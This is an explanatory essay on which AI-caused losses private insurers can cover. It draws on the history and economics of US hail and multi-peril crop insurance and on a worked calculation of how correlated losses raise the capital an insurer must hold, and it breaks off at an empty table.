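# Which AI-caused harms can private insurers cover? Applying the test that separates hail insurance from multi-peril crop insurance

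## What makes a risk insurable by private companies

Insurance companies collect a modest sum each year from many people and pay large sums to the few who suffer a loss. They can do this on their own for some kinds of loss but not others, and crop insurance in the United States includes both kinds. Private companies sell hail insurance at their own risk, and a farmer can claim on it when hail destroys the corn on one farm. They also sell policies that cover drought, which can ruin the corn across a whole state, but they do so under a federal program in which the government pays much of the premium and takes over part of the losses.

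Losses caused by artificial intelligence can likewise be isolated or widespread. Suppose a company's chatbot gives a customer false information, the customer loses money by acting on it, and the company has to pay. If the falsehood comes from a defect in a foundation model, a general AI model from one developer on which many companies build their own products, thousands of companies may face the same claim in the same month. Each customer loses about as much as before, but an insurer that covers several hundred of those companies may have to pay hundreds of claims at once.

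Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and identified dependence on a few foundation models as the clearest new problem for insurers. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who, according to remarks reported by the Financial Times, thinks insurers may absorb a very large AI loss at one customer but cannot readily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" that begins with one AI provider's mistake.

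The usual explanation for the difference between hail and multi-peril crop insurance is that hail strikes scattered farms, while drought strikes thousands at once. Drought losses are correlated, meaning that they tend to hit many policyholders in the same period because they share a cause. An underwriter or regulator might not be able to use this explanation as a test of which AI harms private companies can cover. Correlation may be only part of the explanation even for crops, and the cause of an AI harm is harder to identify than the cause of hail damage. For example, a chatbot's false promise of a refund could come from one company's careless setup or from the underlying model, and only a fault in the model resembles drought.

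### How an insurer stays solvent

In a hypothetical example, an insurer covers 1,000 farms, each with a 1 percent chance per year of losing a $100,000 crop to hail. The expected loss, meaning the average cost of claims over many years, is 1 percent of $100,000, or $1,000 per farm per year. The premium, which is what the farmer pays for the cover, has to be higher than that, say $1,400.

Biener and Eling (2012), in *Insurability in Microinsurance Markets*, divide the premium into four parts: the expected loss, an allowance for normal year-to-year variation in claims, an allowance for the chance that the insurer has estimated the odds wrongly, and expenses. In the example, the extra $400 might be $100 for variation, $100 for wrong estimates and $200 for expenses. An insurer with decades of hail records can keep the allowance for wrong estimates small, but an insurer with no records has to guess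 the odds and so adds a larger one.

Pooling makes insurance possible. An insurer with a single farm pays either nothing or $100,000. With 1,000 farms it expects ten claims a year, and if the farms' losses are independent (hail on one does not make hail on another more or less likely), it will have between four and sixteen claims in more than nineteen years out of twenty. With 100,000 farms it expects 1,000 claims and will seldom miss that figure by more than about six percent. By the law of large numbers, the average loss per policy varies less as the number of independent risks in the pool grows.

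Even a good pool has bad years, so the insurer holds capital, which is money beyond what it needs for expected claims. Twenty claims in one year would cost the example insurer $2 million against $1.4 million in premiums, leaving a $600,000 shortfall before expenses. A year that bad should come less than once in two centuries.

The insurer can also pass on part of its losses by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. It might pay a reinsurer to cover claims above $1.5 million in a year. The first $1.5 million, which the insurer still covers, is its retention. Farmers have retentions too, such as the first $5,000 of any loss. A limit is the most that a policy or group of policies will pay, which here is $100,000 for each farmer and perhaps $3 million for the reinsurer. The economists Cutler and Zeckhauser found that this kind of contract, in which the insurer bears small losses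 and the reinsurer large ones, is the best design when the two sides differ in what they know about the probability of a loss but not about its size.

If the risk were drought instead of hail, and a drought struck all 1,000 farms together one year in a hundred, the expected loss would still be $1,000 per farm. But in the drought year the insurer would owe $100 million, and insuring more farms in the same region would increase that amount. Even if the insurer spent none of its premiums, it would need about seventy years without a drought to collect that much.

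### Berliner's nine criteria

Correlation is one of several criteria for whether a risk is insurable. Insurance researchers often start from nine that Berliner proposed in 1982. Biener and Eling, who used them to study cheap policies for poor households, sort them into three groups.

| Group | Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Actuarial | 1. Randomness of loss | Losses strike independently, and the insurer can predict how often |
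| Actuarial | 2. Maximum possible loss | The insurer can survive the worst single event |
| Actuarial | 3. Average loss per event | A typical loss is moderate |
| Actuarial | 4. Loss exposure | The pool of insured risks is large |
| Actuarial | 5. Information asymmetry | Buyers' private knowledge and behavior do not wreck the pool |
| Market | 6. Insurance premium | The price covers the insurer's costs and buyers can afford it |
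| Market | 7. Cover limits | The most a policy will pay is enough to be useful and safe for the insurer |
| Societal | 8. Public policy | The cover fits society's values and does not encourage crime |
| Societal | 9. Legal restrictions | The law allows the insurer to sell it |

The fourth line differs from Berliner's original, which required losses to happen often. Biener and Eling replaced this with the size of the pool, arguing that very frequent losses are expensive to insure because the cost of handling each claim uses up the benefit. Their sixth line is also milder. Berliner required a sufficient return on capital, while they require only that the premium cover all costs, including the cost of capital.

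The fifth criterion covers two problems. Adverse selection means that people who know they are at high risk tend to buy the most insurance. If farmers with poor soil and farmers with good soil pay the same premium, some of those with good soil may drop out, the insurer then has to raise the price, and more low-risk farmers leave. Moral hazard means that people tend to take less care, or to cause losses, once they are insured.

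The crop comparison mainly tests the first two criteria, randomness of loss and maximum possible loss. As *AIDS and the Limits of Insurability* points out, the nine criteria are not all independent, and these two are an example. In a pool of independent hail risks, a year in which every farm claims is possible in theory but will never happen. If the farms' losses share a cause, such a year could really happen, so failing the first criterion leads to failing the second.

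Berliner's randomness criterion also combines independence and predictability. Losses can be independent but hard to predict, or predictable on average but liable to occur all at once. Leung and colleagues, who condensed the criteria for use on AI, treat independence as a separate criterion and put the insurer's ability to estimate probability and severity under another heading. The separation is useful because comparing hail with drought mainly tests independence. The comparison offers little guidance on a new technology with a short claims record, where estimation may be the harder part.

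Insurability seems to depend on more than whether losses are correlated. Biener and Eling reviewed 131 articles on insurance for poor households and counted how many discussed each criterion as a problem. Information asymmetry came up in 41 percent and the premium in 38 percent, compared with 16 percent for randomness and 5 percent for maximum possible loss. These counts reflect what researchers chose to write about, in markets very unlike US commercial insurance, and do not rank the obstacles by severity.

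Ceballos, Hazell and colleagues write in *Agricultural Insurance* that insurance works best when the risk is known, when it is unlikely to hit all the insured at once, and when the insured cannot influence it. They say hail is one of the few farming perils that meet these conditions. Most other farm risks fail several of them: insurers lack yield records for individual farms, neighboring farms suffer losses together, and a poor harvest can result from careless farming as well as bad weather. Hail and drought therefore differ in more than how correlated their losses are, so the success of hail insurance does not prove that independent losses alone were responsible.

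### Who carries crop risk in the United States today

A hail-only policy, one of the two main kinds of crop insurance, pays for damage from hail and sometimes from fire and a few other named perils. According to the NAIC (2024), the association of US state insurance regulators, private companies sell it under state regulation, farmers can buy it at any time in the growing season, and the federal government does not reinsure it.

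Multi-peril crop insurance covers a shortfall in a farm's yield or revenue from almost any natural cause, and farmers must buy it before planting. Congress set up the federal program in 1938, after private attempts to offer such insurance had failed. *Federal Crop Insurance*, a primer for Congress (Rosch 2021), lists drought, flooding, frost, plant disease, insects and hail among the causes of loss. A farmer can therefore insure against hail under either a multi-peril policy or a separate hail policy, but the contract that private companies sell without federal help is narrow.

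Private companies sell both hail insurance and federal multi-peril crop insurance. By Rosch's count, sixteen companies sold the federal policies in 2019, and they also handled the claims. Each company must sign a Standard Reinsurance Agreement with the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation, the government-owned body that finances the program. The agreement sets the terms on which the corporation subsidizes and reinsures the company's policies. The Department of Agriculture sets the premium rates and helps pay the companies' running costs. From fiscal year 2010 to 2019, the program paid farmers and ranchers nearly $85 billion for losses and made more than $14 billion in reinsurance payments to the companies.

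Federal crop insurance is much larger than private crop insurance. The NAIC reports that 2022 premiums came to nearly $19 billion for multi-peril policies and over $1.4 billion for private ones. *Best's Market Segment Report* (2025), from AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, has figures for 2024. The Federal Crop Insurance Corporation's *Nationwide Summary* (2026) gives the federal total for 2025, and its *Nationwide Summary* (2026) by insurance plan gives the running total for 2026.

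| Crop year | Private crop premium | Federal program premium | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | over $1.4 billion | nearly $19 billion | NAIC |
| 2024 | $1.48 billion | $17.4 billion | AM Best |
| 2025 | – | $16.8 billion | Federal Crop Insurance Corporation |
| 2026, to September 7 | – | $18.8 billion | Federal Crop Insurance Corporation |

AM Best's 2022 total of $21.5 billion is about $1 billion more than the two NAIC figures combined. Livestock cover is counted separately, and ranchers spent $1.1 billion on it in 2025, according to Insurance Business' *Crop insurance hits all‑time high as 2026 deadline nears*. By any of these counts, private cover is a small share of the market, about eight percent of crop premiums in 2024.

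The federal government does two jobs in multi-peril crop insurance. It provides reinsurance for bad years, when thousands of farms claim at once, and it subsidizes premiums to persuade farmers to buy. In 2025 premiums totaled $16.8 billion, of which taxpayers paid $10.6 billion and farmers $6.2 billion. Claims so far are $11.5 billion, a loss ratio (claims divided by premiums) of 68 percent. Even in that good year, claims were nearly twice what farmers paid. An unsubsidized insurer would have had to charge farmers far more, and some would surely have gone without insurance, even if the government had still provided reinsurance.

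The same records include what looks like a small example of correlated losses. In 2025, 37 policies on tangors, a citrus fruit, earned premium, and 28 of them led to claims, compared with about a third of policies across the whole program. Payments on the tangor policies came to 735 percent of premiums. The groves probably shared the same weather, since groves of one specialty fruit tend to lie in the same district. A company that insured only tangors would have been in serious financial trouble.

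A much larger case was the windstorm that crossed Iowa on August 10, 2020. The NAIC puts the federally insured corn and soybeans in the hardest-hit counties at nearly $6 billion. That is the most the program could have owed there, not the actual claims, but it is about four times what all private crop insurers in the country collect in a year. Insurable risks can also lose money for a while. AM Best noted in 2025 that hail was still causing private crop insurers difficulty and that they had taken steps to improve their results.

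### The steps of the test

Applying the crop comparison to AI takes seven steps, and the order matters because an answer at one step can make a later one unnecessary.

1. Check the test on crops. If private insurers gave up on drought mainly because of adverse selection or missing records, then correlation is the wrong thing to measure in AI.

2. Calculate. Correlation is a matter of degree, and "many at once" has to become a number: how much capital the insurer needs for the bad year, and how much holding that capital adds to the premium.

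3. Look for shared causes. For AI this means finding what many policyholders have in common, such as a foundation model or a software update, and adding up what an insurer could owe across all its policies if that one thing failed. Insurers call this total their accumulation.

4. Check the other criteria. A chatbot error that stays within one company may pass on independence and still be uninsurable, if nobody can estimate how often it happens or establish afterwards that the AI caused the loss.

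5. Try policy terms and private capital. An insurer that cannot carry a whole risk may be able to carry part of it, with a lower limit, a shorter list of covered causes, or more reinsurance. The hail-only policy is itself a product of this step, since it takes one peril out of the many that can ruin a crop.

6. Consider government, and only for what remains. A government backstop is a public promise to pay insured losses above a set level. It helps with a rare, enormous loss that private capital will not cover. It does nothing for a risk that fails because insurers cannot verify claims.

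7. Sort the harms. The useful unit is the particular harm with its particular cause, because "AI risk" as a whole is too mixed to get one answer. Insurers already work this way to some extent: Leung and colleagues found some of them advertising cover for named AI failures while others were adding exclusions for AI to their ordinary liability policies.

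## Why private insurers kept hail cover and failed at multi-peril cover

American companies have sold hail insurance to farmers since the 1880s. Several also tried to sell multi-peril cover before the federal government began offering it in 1938, and all of them failed. Correlated losses from drought may be only part of the reason, because some of the companies also sold policies to farmers whose crops were already dying, and one insured farmers against falling prices just before prices collapsed.

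### The private attempts, 1899 to 1938

Tobacco farmers in Connecticut formed the first organized crop insurance company in the United States in the 1880s to cover hail, according to *Evolution of the U.S. Crop Insurance Program* (Worth, 2019), a history by the chief actuary of the federal agency that runs the program. By about 1920 hail insurance was a sizable business. V. N. Valgren of the Department of Agriculture told the Casualty Actuarial Society, probably in 1922 since he spoke of policies from 1920 as recent, that premiums had passed $30 million in the best year. About 60 fire insurance companies collected more than half of that as a sideline, and 41 mutual companies (owned by their policyholders) and four state governments collected the rest.

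Hail was also a minor cause of crop damage. By Valgren's figures, wheat growers lost an average of 12.38 percent of their crop each year to lack of moisture from 1909 to 1918, 1.1 percent to hail, and 28.77 percent to all causes together. The department's crop reporters estimated these losses against a nearly perfect harvest, so the total includes a good deal of ordinary shortfall. The companies had built their business on a peril that did little damage on average but could destroy a farmer's whole crop. Valgren explained that drought and frost usually cover wide areas, while hail cuts narrow paths and can ruin one farm without touching the next.

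Government Executive's *Tracing the Roots of Crop Insurance* dates the earliest general crop policy on record to 1899, when a Minneapolis company offered midwestern farmers cover at 25 cents an acre. Valgren called some policies of 1917 the first attempts of this kind. He was discussing "recent years", so he may have meant the first by established fire insurers, or he may not have known about the Minneapolis company.

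In 1917 three fire insurance companies offered general crop cover in North Dakota, South Dakota and Montana, insuring against every hazard, including hail, except fire, flood, winterkill and careless farming. At least two of the companies insured crops for $7 an acre. If a crop partly failed, the company valued the surviving grain at prices fixed in the policy, such as $1 a bushel for wheat, and paid the difference between that value and the $7. A farmer who harvested 5 bushels of wheat an acre would receive $2 an acre, whatever the market price that autumn.

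A severe drought then hit large parts of the three states. The companies had also done too little to stop farmers from buying cover after serious damage. They refused to honor a considerable part of the claims. Some pleaded that they could not pay in full, some accused farmers of fraud, and they tentatively settled many claims by returning the premium. Valgren blamed both the drought and the late sales, without saying how much each had cost. The two probably made each other worse, because farmers are most tempted to buy late when wheat is visibly failing across the district, so a drought would bring in a rush of bad risks as well as claims.

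As far as Valgren knew, nobody sold general crop insurance for the next two years. In 1920 a company tried again with a different contract, which covered drought, frost, flood, insects and disease but not hail, fire or wind. The company insured what the farmer had invested in each acre, and it valued the harvest at the market price on the day of settlement. Valgren gave the example of a farmer with $12 of cover per acre and a damaged crop of 8 bushels per acre. If wheat sells for $1.50 a bushel, the crop is worth $12 and the company owes nothing. If wheat falls to 80 cents, the same crop is worth $6.40 and the company owes $5.60. At that price it would owe $2.40 even on a damaged crop of 12 bushels. Prices fell much further in 1920 than the company had expected, and it lost heavily.

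The 1920 failure supports the correlation explanation, although the shared cause was the grain market. Wheat farmers all sell into much the same market, so a company that guarantees its customers a price can owe nearly all of them at once, whereas a drought misses some counties.

A third contract protected the company against price changes in both directions. The company could pay the shortfall in money or the cost of replacing the missing grain, whichever was less. For the same 8-bushel crop insured at $12, it would owe $4 if wheat stayed at $1, $3.20 if wheat fell to 80 cents, and nothing if wheat rose to $1.50. Valgren did not expect farmers to accept this. The contract also required five years of yield figures, which few farmers kept.

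In a 1982 thesis on the history of crop insurance, R. A. Kramer found similar problems among the other private companies that tried. As Government Executive summarizes the thesis, insurers could not work out average yields, and some kept all their business in one region. Bankers, who often doubled as insurance agents, sold policies on crops they knew would fail so that the insurer would cover the bank's bad loans. The companies that insured prices lost the most. According to Worth, two small Kansas companies also tried and failed in the 1930s.

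Droughts in 1934 and 1936 turned crop insurance into an election issue. A committee appointed by President Franklin Roosevelt reported in 1937 that fire and hail insurers thought a nationwide program was too large for them. The next year, Congress created the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation with $100 million in capital. At first it insured only wheat.

The federal program then repeated several of the private companies' mistakes. Farmers could buy cover until planting time, even if conditions already looked poor, and until 1945 local committees of farmers decided how much their neighbors had lost. Drought and winterkill caused heavy losses, and in 1943 Congress gave the corporation only enough money to close down. Congress restarted the program in 1944 with an earlier sales deadline and adjusters who answered to the corporation. Worth reports that results on wheat then "improved greatly".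 The weather may have helped, but the improvement suggests that lax sales rules and claims handling had caused some of the earlier losses. The program also lost heavily on cotton in 1945 and 1946, mainly because of drought in the Southwest. By the end of 1946 the corporation had lost over three-quarters of its original capital.

By then, federal law also allowed the corporation to reinsure private companies that wanted to offer crop insurance. A few companies considered it, but none signed up. Government reinsurance is the obvious remedy for correlated losses, so one might expect some company to have accepted if correlation had been the only obstacle. But the terms may have been poor, and the private failures were still recent.

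### How much correlation adds to an insurer's risk

*Systemic Risk, Reinsurance, and the Failure of Crop Insurance Markets* (Miranda and Glauber, 1997) makes the best-known argument that correlation is to blame. It holds that private crop insurance markets are "doomed to fail" without affordable reinsurance, because weather makes farms' yields move together and insurers therefore cannot pool the risk.

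*Systemic Risk in U.S. Crop and Revenue Insurance Programs* (Mason, Hayes and Lence, 2001) modeled the portfolios of the ten largest US crop insurers using historical yields, adjusted for rising productivity so that a normal harvest from decades ago would not look like a crop failure. It calculated each portfolio's coefficient of variation, meaning the typical year-to-year swing in claims divided by average claims, once with the correlations found in the historical yields and once with every correlation set to zero. The coefficient was between 22 and 49 times larger with the historical correlations, and poor diversification by the insurers did not seem to be the cause.

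Suppose an insurer expects to pay $100 million in claims a year, and that claims would typically be within $3 million of that if farms' losses were independent. Multiplying that $3 million by 22 to 49 gives a typical error of $66 million to $147 million, so the insurer cannot rely on its average claims to predict next year's.

Farms with independent losses are a hypothetical benchmark, so Miranda and Glauber also compared crop insurers with companies selling ordinary property and liability insurance. *Is Government Involvement Really Necessary* (Feng and Hayes, 2014) reports that they found crop insurers' portfolios to be about ten times as risky. This gap is presumably smaller than the one with independent farms because losses in ordinary insurance are somewhat correlated too. Private companies insure roofs, for example, and one windstorm can damage every roof in a town.

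Miranda and Glauber proposed a private remedy, area-yield reinsurance, which pays the insurer according to the average yield of a whole area. For example, an insurer with corn policies all over a state where the expected yield is 180 bushels an acre might buy a contract that pays whenever the state average falls below 160. If a drought cuts the average to 120, the reinsurer pays for the 40-bushel shortfall on an agreed number of acres. If a flooded creek ruins one farm in a good year, the state average hardly moves and the insurer pays that claim itself, which it can afford because such losses average out across farms. The reinsurer can use published yield figures, so it never has to inspect a farm. Miranda and Glauber calculated that such contracts would reduce crop insurers' risk to the level usual in property and liability insurance.

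This result therefore limits how much correlation can explain. Correlation makes multi-peril cover unworkable for an insurer on its own, but a reinsurer willing to sell the right contract at a reasonable price could remove most of the problem. The calculation varies only the correlations, so it cannot show whether correlation was a bigger obstacle than bad claims or reluctant buyers.

### Whether a wider pool helps

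An insurer might also manage drought risk by covering crops in distant regions. If the correlation between losses faded quickly with distance, a company could insure both Iowa corn and Texas cotton and do without reinsurance.

To estimate what the government's reinsurance was worth, Mason and colleagues modeled how yields move together across the country. They used yields from 1972 to 1997 in more than 1,200 counties for each of corn, soybeans and wheat. They estimated how closely each county's yield followed its district's, each district's followed its state's, and each state's followed the nation's, and then simulated 2,500 years of harvests. The correlations were very high in the main growing areas and weaker, though generally positive, elsewhere. This makes it harder for an insurer to spread its risk, because most of the insurable crop grows where yields move together most closely. *On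 the systemic nature of weather risk*, a study of insurance payments tied to temperature and rainfall, also found strong dependence over large regions. It concludes, from what it calls a rather weak database, that selling over a wider area reduces an insurer's risk only to a limited extent.

A more ambitious version of the same idea is to combine several crops and countries. Feng and Hayes (2016), in *Diversifying systemic risk in agriculture*, tested whether this could make crop losses poolable. They looked separately at whether yields generally move together and whether they fail together in the worst years, a pattern statisticians call tail dependence. Two harvests can look almost unrelated for twenty years and then both fail in the twenty-first, so an insurer that relied on the twenty ordinary years would hold too little capital.

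The 2012 drought gives a rough idea of how much a national pool can reduce losses. Illinois was the worst-hit state in the federal program, with a loss ratio of 445 percent, according to the claims-management association CLM, so an insurer confined to Illinois would have paid out more than four times its premiums. *Crop Insurance and Private Sector Delivery* (Glauber 2016) reports that claims across the program exceeded premiums by $6.3 billion on premiums of $11.1 billion, which works out to a loss ratio of about 157 percent. Spreading the business over the whole country and more than a hundred crops removed most of the excess but still left a very large loss.

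### Hail and multi-peril results year by year

Annual loss ratios show how differently the two kinds of insurance behave. The hail column below comes from the industry magazine Crop Insurance Today, in its issues of 2015 and 2020, and the federal columns come from Glauber. Under the federal agreement a company sorts its multi-peril policies into separate funds. It keeps most of the risk on policies in the Commercial Fund, and passes most of it to the government on policies in the Assigned Risk Fund. (A third, intermediate fund existed until 2010.)

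| Crop year | Private crop-hail | Federal multi-peril, Commercial Fund | Federal multi-peril, Assigned Risk Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 44% | 51% | 78% |
| 2006 | 50% | 61% | 122% |
| 2007 | 48% | 47% | 70% |
| 2008 | 83% | 83% | 105% |
| 2009 | 91% | 44% | 99% |
| 2010 | 67% | 50% | 81% |
| 2011 | 116% | 77% | 152% |
| 2012 | 74% | 164% | 128% |
| 2013 | 68% | 95% | 134% |
| 2014 | 122% | 83% | 118% |
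| 2015 | 76% | 58% | 88% |

In 2012 the hail business had an ordinary year while the federal program had its worst in two decades. The contrast was sharpest in Illinois, where the loss ratio was 71 percent for hail (Crop Insurance Today, 2013) and 445 percent for multi-peril cover. In Kentucky the two ratios were close, at 295 percent for hail and 332 percent for multi-peril, but Kentucky is not among the twenty largest states for hail insurance, and a few storms can swing the loss ratio of a small pool.

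In the ten years other than 2012, the Commercial Fund's loss ratio stayed between 44 and 95 percent, while hail's ranged from 44 to 122. Over all eleven years the averages were nearly the same, 76 percent for hail and 74 for the Commercial Fund. Some of the difference in range is to be expected, because the federal program is more than ten times larger and its loss ratio should vary less in normal weather. Still, an insurer that looked at most of this period without seeing 2012 could easily have concluded that multi-peril cover was the safer business.

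Hail losses are also correlated. On June 3, 2014, storms in Nebraska caused $144.9 million in hail and wind claims, according to Crop Insurance Today (2015), and the ten worst storm days that year cost $420 million, roughly a third of all claims. Even so, 2014 was only the third year since 1948 in which crop-hail claims exceeded premiums nationwide. It happened again in 2020, when companies paid $1.15 billion in claims on $1.01 billion of premium, according to Crop Insurance Today (2021).

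The difference between hail and multi-peril cover is the size of the worst year's loss. In 2014 hail insurers paid out about $218 million more than they collected, or 22 percent of a year's premium. In 2012 the federal multi-peril program paid out $6.3 billion more than it collected, which was 57 percent of its premium and more than six times what the entire hail business collects in a year. Private companies bore $1.3 billion of the $6.3 billion and taxpayers bore the other $5 billion.

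A single drought can ruin a crop insurer even when the government takes most of the loss. American Growers, then the largest crop insurer in the country, collapsed in 2002. It had expanded fast by paying agents high commissions, and when drought in Nebraska eliminated the profits it expected, it could not cover its costs. Glauber notes that observers blamed the commissions at least in part, so correlated losses were not the only cause.

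### Verification, hidden risk and reluctant buyers

Several agricultural economists, including Glauber himself, think correlation gets too much of the blame for the failure of multi-peril cover. *Agricultural Insurance in Developed Countries* (Smith and Glauber, 2012) attributes the success of hail cover to how easy hail is to verify. An adjuster can see that hail fell and roughly what it did. A low yield is much harder to interpret, because it may come from drought or from a farmer who skimped on fertilizer, and checking how thousands of farmers treated their fields is expensive. Moral hazard and adverse selection are therefore worse for multi-peril cover, whether or not farms' losses are correlated.

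The federal program's long-run results support this. Correlation makes claims swing widely from year to year but does not raise their average, so an insurer with correct prices should roughly break even over a long enough period. Worth reports that the program's loss ratio averaged 151 percent from 1980 to 1994. That period is fairly short and includes the 1988 drought and the 1993 floods. But from 1948 to 1980, when the program was small and restricted its cover, the average was 98 percent. A large part of the difference seems to come from prices that were too low for the farmers who bought. In the 1980s only about a fifth of eligible acreage was in the program, and the farmers with most to gain had the strongest reason to join. By 2010 participation had passed 80 percent, which Smith and Glauber attribute to larger subsidies. They see no sign that the government had become better at telling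 good risks from bad.

The two federal columns in the table give another clue to why private multi-peril cover failed. Companies must charge the government's rates and accept every eligible farmer, but they can choose the fund for each policy, and they try to put those likely to lose money in the Assigned Risk Fund. In Glauber's figures for 1992 to 2015, that fund had a higher loss ratio than the Commercial Fund in 22 of 24 years, with a simple average of 124 percent against 83 percent. The official rates evidently missed differences in risk that the companies could see, and a farmer presumably knows still more about his own land. In the other two years, 1993 and 2012, picking safer policies did not help because widespread losses struck the Corn Belt, where the companies had the policies they thought safest.

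Weak demand may be an even bigger obstacle. Smith and Glauber reviewed four studies of what farmers would pay for crop insurance. In one Australian study, more than 56 percent of farmers would not consider rainfall insurance, and almost nobody would buy it if the premium was more than 20 percent above the expected loss. Another study found that a margin of 5 percent would put off enough buyers to keep private insurers out. Farmers have other ways to manage risk, such as irrigating, growing several crops, saving, or taking a job off the farm. *The US Federal Crop Insurance Program* (Smith 2017) puts the margin that companies need at 20 to 25 percent or more, even for the cheapest kinds of crop insurance. If these figures are right, companies could not sell unsubsidized policies widely at a price that covers their margin, and correlated losses would hardly be needed to explain why private multi-peril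 cover failed.

Smith goes further, arguing that systemic risk is a poor excuse for a program that mainly transfers money to farmers and insurance companies. An insurer with too much drought risk can pay a reinsurer to take it. A reinsurer that also covers hurricanes and car accidents should find drought risk attractive, because drought losses are largely unrelated to either. He cites an estimate that, in the worst case, reinsurers covering the whole US program would pay about $25 billion more than they received in premiums. Major hurricanes had already cost reinsurers more than $60 billion beyond premiums over fifteen years. Goodwin (2013), in *Agricultural Reinsurance Issues*, likewise calls limited reinsurance capacity "not a persuasive argument" for government involvement, and points to catastrophe bonds and other financial instruments as additional sources of money.

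These arguments are good for the present but much weaker for 1917 or 1937, when companies had no such market on anything like today's scale, and when hail and fire insurers themselves thought a national program was beyond them. Lobbying cannot explain the early failures either, since there was no federal program to lobby for. Smith's evidence on lobbying concerns laws passed from 1980 onward. It helps explain why the program grew so large and perhaps why no private rival has appeared since, because a company selling unsubsidized cover would be competing with policies for which taxpayers pay more than half the premium.

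The two sides also disagree less than it first appears. Smith and Glauber accept that insurers would pass the cost of reinsurance on to farmers through higher premiums. Feng and Hayes likewise say that where governments do not subsidize insurance, farmers pay for systemic risk or go without cover. Correlated losses raise the price of a policy, and weak demand means that farmers will not pay the higher price. Whether to call the result a market failure matters more for farm policy than for deciding what can be insured.

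Mason and colleagues estimated that the government's reinsurance of corn, soybeans and wheat in 1997 was worth $78.7 million, with a 5 percent chance of costing the government $1 billion or more. Premiums for all crops were about $1.7 billion that year. If the three crops made up at least half of that, the reinsurance was worth about 5 to 9 percent of their premiums. A private reinsurer would charge more, because it has to earn a return on the capital it sets aside for a billion-dollar loss. So correlation adds a moderate amount to the price, probably less than the cost of selling policies and checking claims. But several of the surveyed farmers' limits were also around 5 or 10 percent, so the price of correlation alone could have been enough to lose them as customers.

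### How far correlation explains the split

A 2008 World Bank survey of 21 high-income countries, which Smith and Glauber cite, found the same pattern outside the United States. In the seven countries without subsidies, farmers could commonly buy hail or other named-peril cover, but multi-peril crop insurance was available in only one. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be an accident of American history. The survey does not show what causes it, though, because hail and drought differ in more than how correlated their losses are.

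Rainfall-index policies are a better test. They pay when a weather station records too little rain, so nobody has to inspect the crop and the farmer cannot influence whether the policy pays. Moral hazard almost disappears, and adverse selection shrinks. Payments are still correlated, because one dry season triggers them across a region. Private companies have rarely sold these policies successfully without subsidies, which suggests that easy verification was not hail insurance's only advantage. It is unclear whether correlation is the reason, since Smith and Glauber put much of the blame on farmers' experience that the index often fails to pay when their own crops fail.

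An example Smith uses for another purpose is close to the opposite case. No insurer guarantees restaurant owners a monthly income. A recession hurts restaurants together, but most bad months have causes specific to one restaurant, such as a poor cook or a new competitor across the street. The losses are probably far less correlated than drought losses, but an insurer would still be foolish to cover them, because an owner with a guaranteed income has little reason to keep customers happy.

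Correlation therefore explains why a company without strong reinsurance could not safely sell multi-peril cover, and why the worst year is so much worse for multi-peril insurers than for hail insurers. It was a main cause of the losses in 1917 and, through prices, in 1920. It does not explain why the federal program lost money on average for fourteen years, or why private multi-peril cover is still missing now that reinsurers could afford the worst case. Unverifiable losses, badly set prices and unwilling buyers explain these better, but none of the studies cited here measures precisely how much each contributed.

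If AI losses are found to be strongly correlated, an insurer will need reinsurance, more capital or narrower cover, and will have to charge for it. The crop record raises the separate question of whether buyers will pay. A finding of weak correlation is even less conclusive, because an AI loss that strikes one company at a time could still be as hard to insure as a restaurant's income.

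## Calculating what correlated losses cost an insurer

Correlated losses raise the premium because the insurer must hold more capital for the worst years. Whether buyers will pay for the cover depends on the size of that increase. In the example below, a shared cause that accounts for a quarter of expected claims multiplies the necessary capital by more than a hundred and nearly triples the premium.

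### Why selling more policies stops helping

Statisticians measure how widely a loss varies by its variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which is easier to interpret because it is in dollars. Suppose an insurer has n policies, each with variance s², and the correlation between any two policies' losses is r, where 0 means no connection and 1 means the losses always move together. The variance of the average loss per policy is then:

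s² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r]

*Crop Insurance Under Catastrophic Risk* (Duncan and Myers, 1997) derives an equivalent formula for total claims. The variance of the total is the sum of every policy's own variance plus a term equal to r × s² for every pair of policies. With n policies, there are n variances and n × (n − 1) pair terms (counting each pair in both orders), and dividing the sum by n² gives the variance of the average. For an insurer with 10,000 policies, the sum contains 10,000 variances and almost 100 million pair terms. Even a correlation of 0.0001, too small to detect in claims records, makes the pair terms add about as much to the total as the policies' own variances.

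If r is zero, the variance is s²/n, which the insurer can make as small as it likes by selling more policies. If r is above zero, selling more policies still shrinks the 1/n part, but the variance never falls below r × s². When r is 0.01, the variance for an insurer with 1,000 policies is only about ten percent above that minimum.

### An example with 10,000 policies

An insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 2 percent chance per year of a $100,000 loss. It expects 200 claims a year, totaling $20 million. The standard deviation of one policy's loss is $14,000. If losses are independent, the formula gives a standard deviation of $140 for the average loss, or $1.4 million for the whole pool, and claims in the worst year in 200 total about $23.7 million. The European Union's Solvency II rules also use a 1-in-200 standard to set the capital an insurer must hold.

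Now suppose that each year there is a 1 percent chance of an event that hits half the policyholders. That event accounts for half a percentage point of each policyholder's 2 percent risk, and unrelated causes account for the other 1.5 points. Expected claims are still about $20 million. In a year without the event, the insurer pays about 150 claims, or $15 million. In a year with the event, it pays 5,000 claims from the event and about 75 others, or $507.5 million. Because the event happens about once a century, the 1-in-200 year is a year with the event.

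Two given policyholders both claim in about 0.28 percent of years, compared with 0.04 percent if their losses were independent. Dividing the difference by the variance of whether a single policy claims (0.02 × 0.98) gives a modest correlation of 0.12. The formula then gives a standard deviation of $4,900 per policy, or $49 million for the pool. That is 35 times the figure for independent losses, a multiple that happens to fall within the range of 22 to 49 for the ten largest US crop insurers.

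*The impact of systemic risk on the diversification benefits of a risk portfolio* (Busse, Dacorogna and Kratz, 2013) calculates the premium by adding expected claims, expenses, and a return to shareholders on the capital they put at risk. That capital is the cost of the bad year minus expected claims. If expenses are ignored and shareholders receive 8 percent a year, the independent pool needs $3.7 million of capital, which costs $0.3 million a year, so premiums come to $20.3 million. The pool with the shared cause needs $487.5 million of capital, which costs $39 million a year. Its premiums come to $59 million, with nearly twice as much going to capital as to claims.

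An insurer might hope to solve this by growing. The table shows the same calculation with ten times as many policies.

| | 10,000 policies, independent | 10,000 policies, shared cause | 100,000 policies, independent | 100,000 policies, shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
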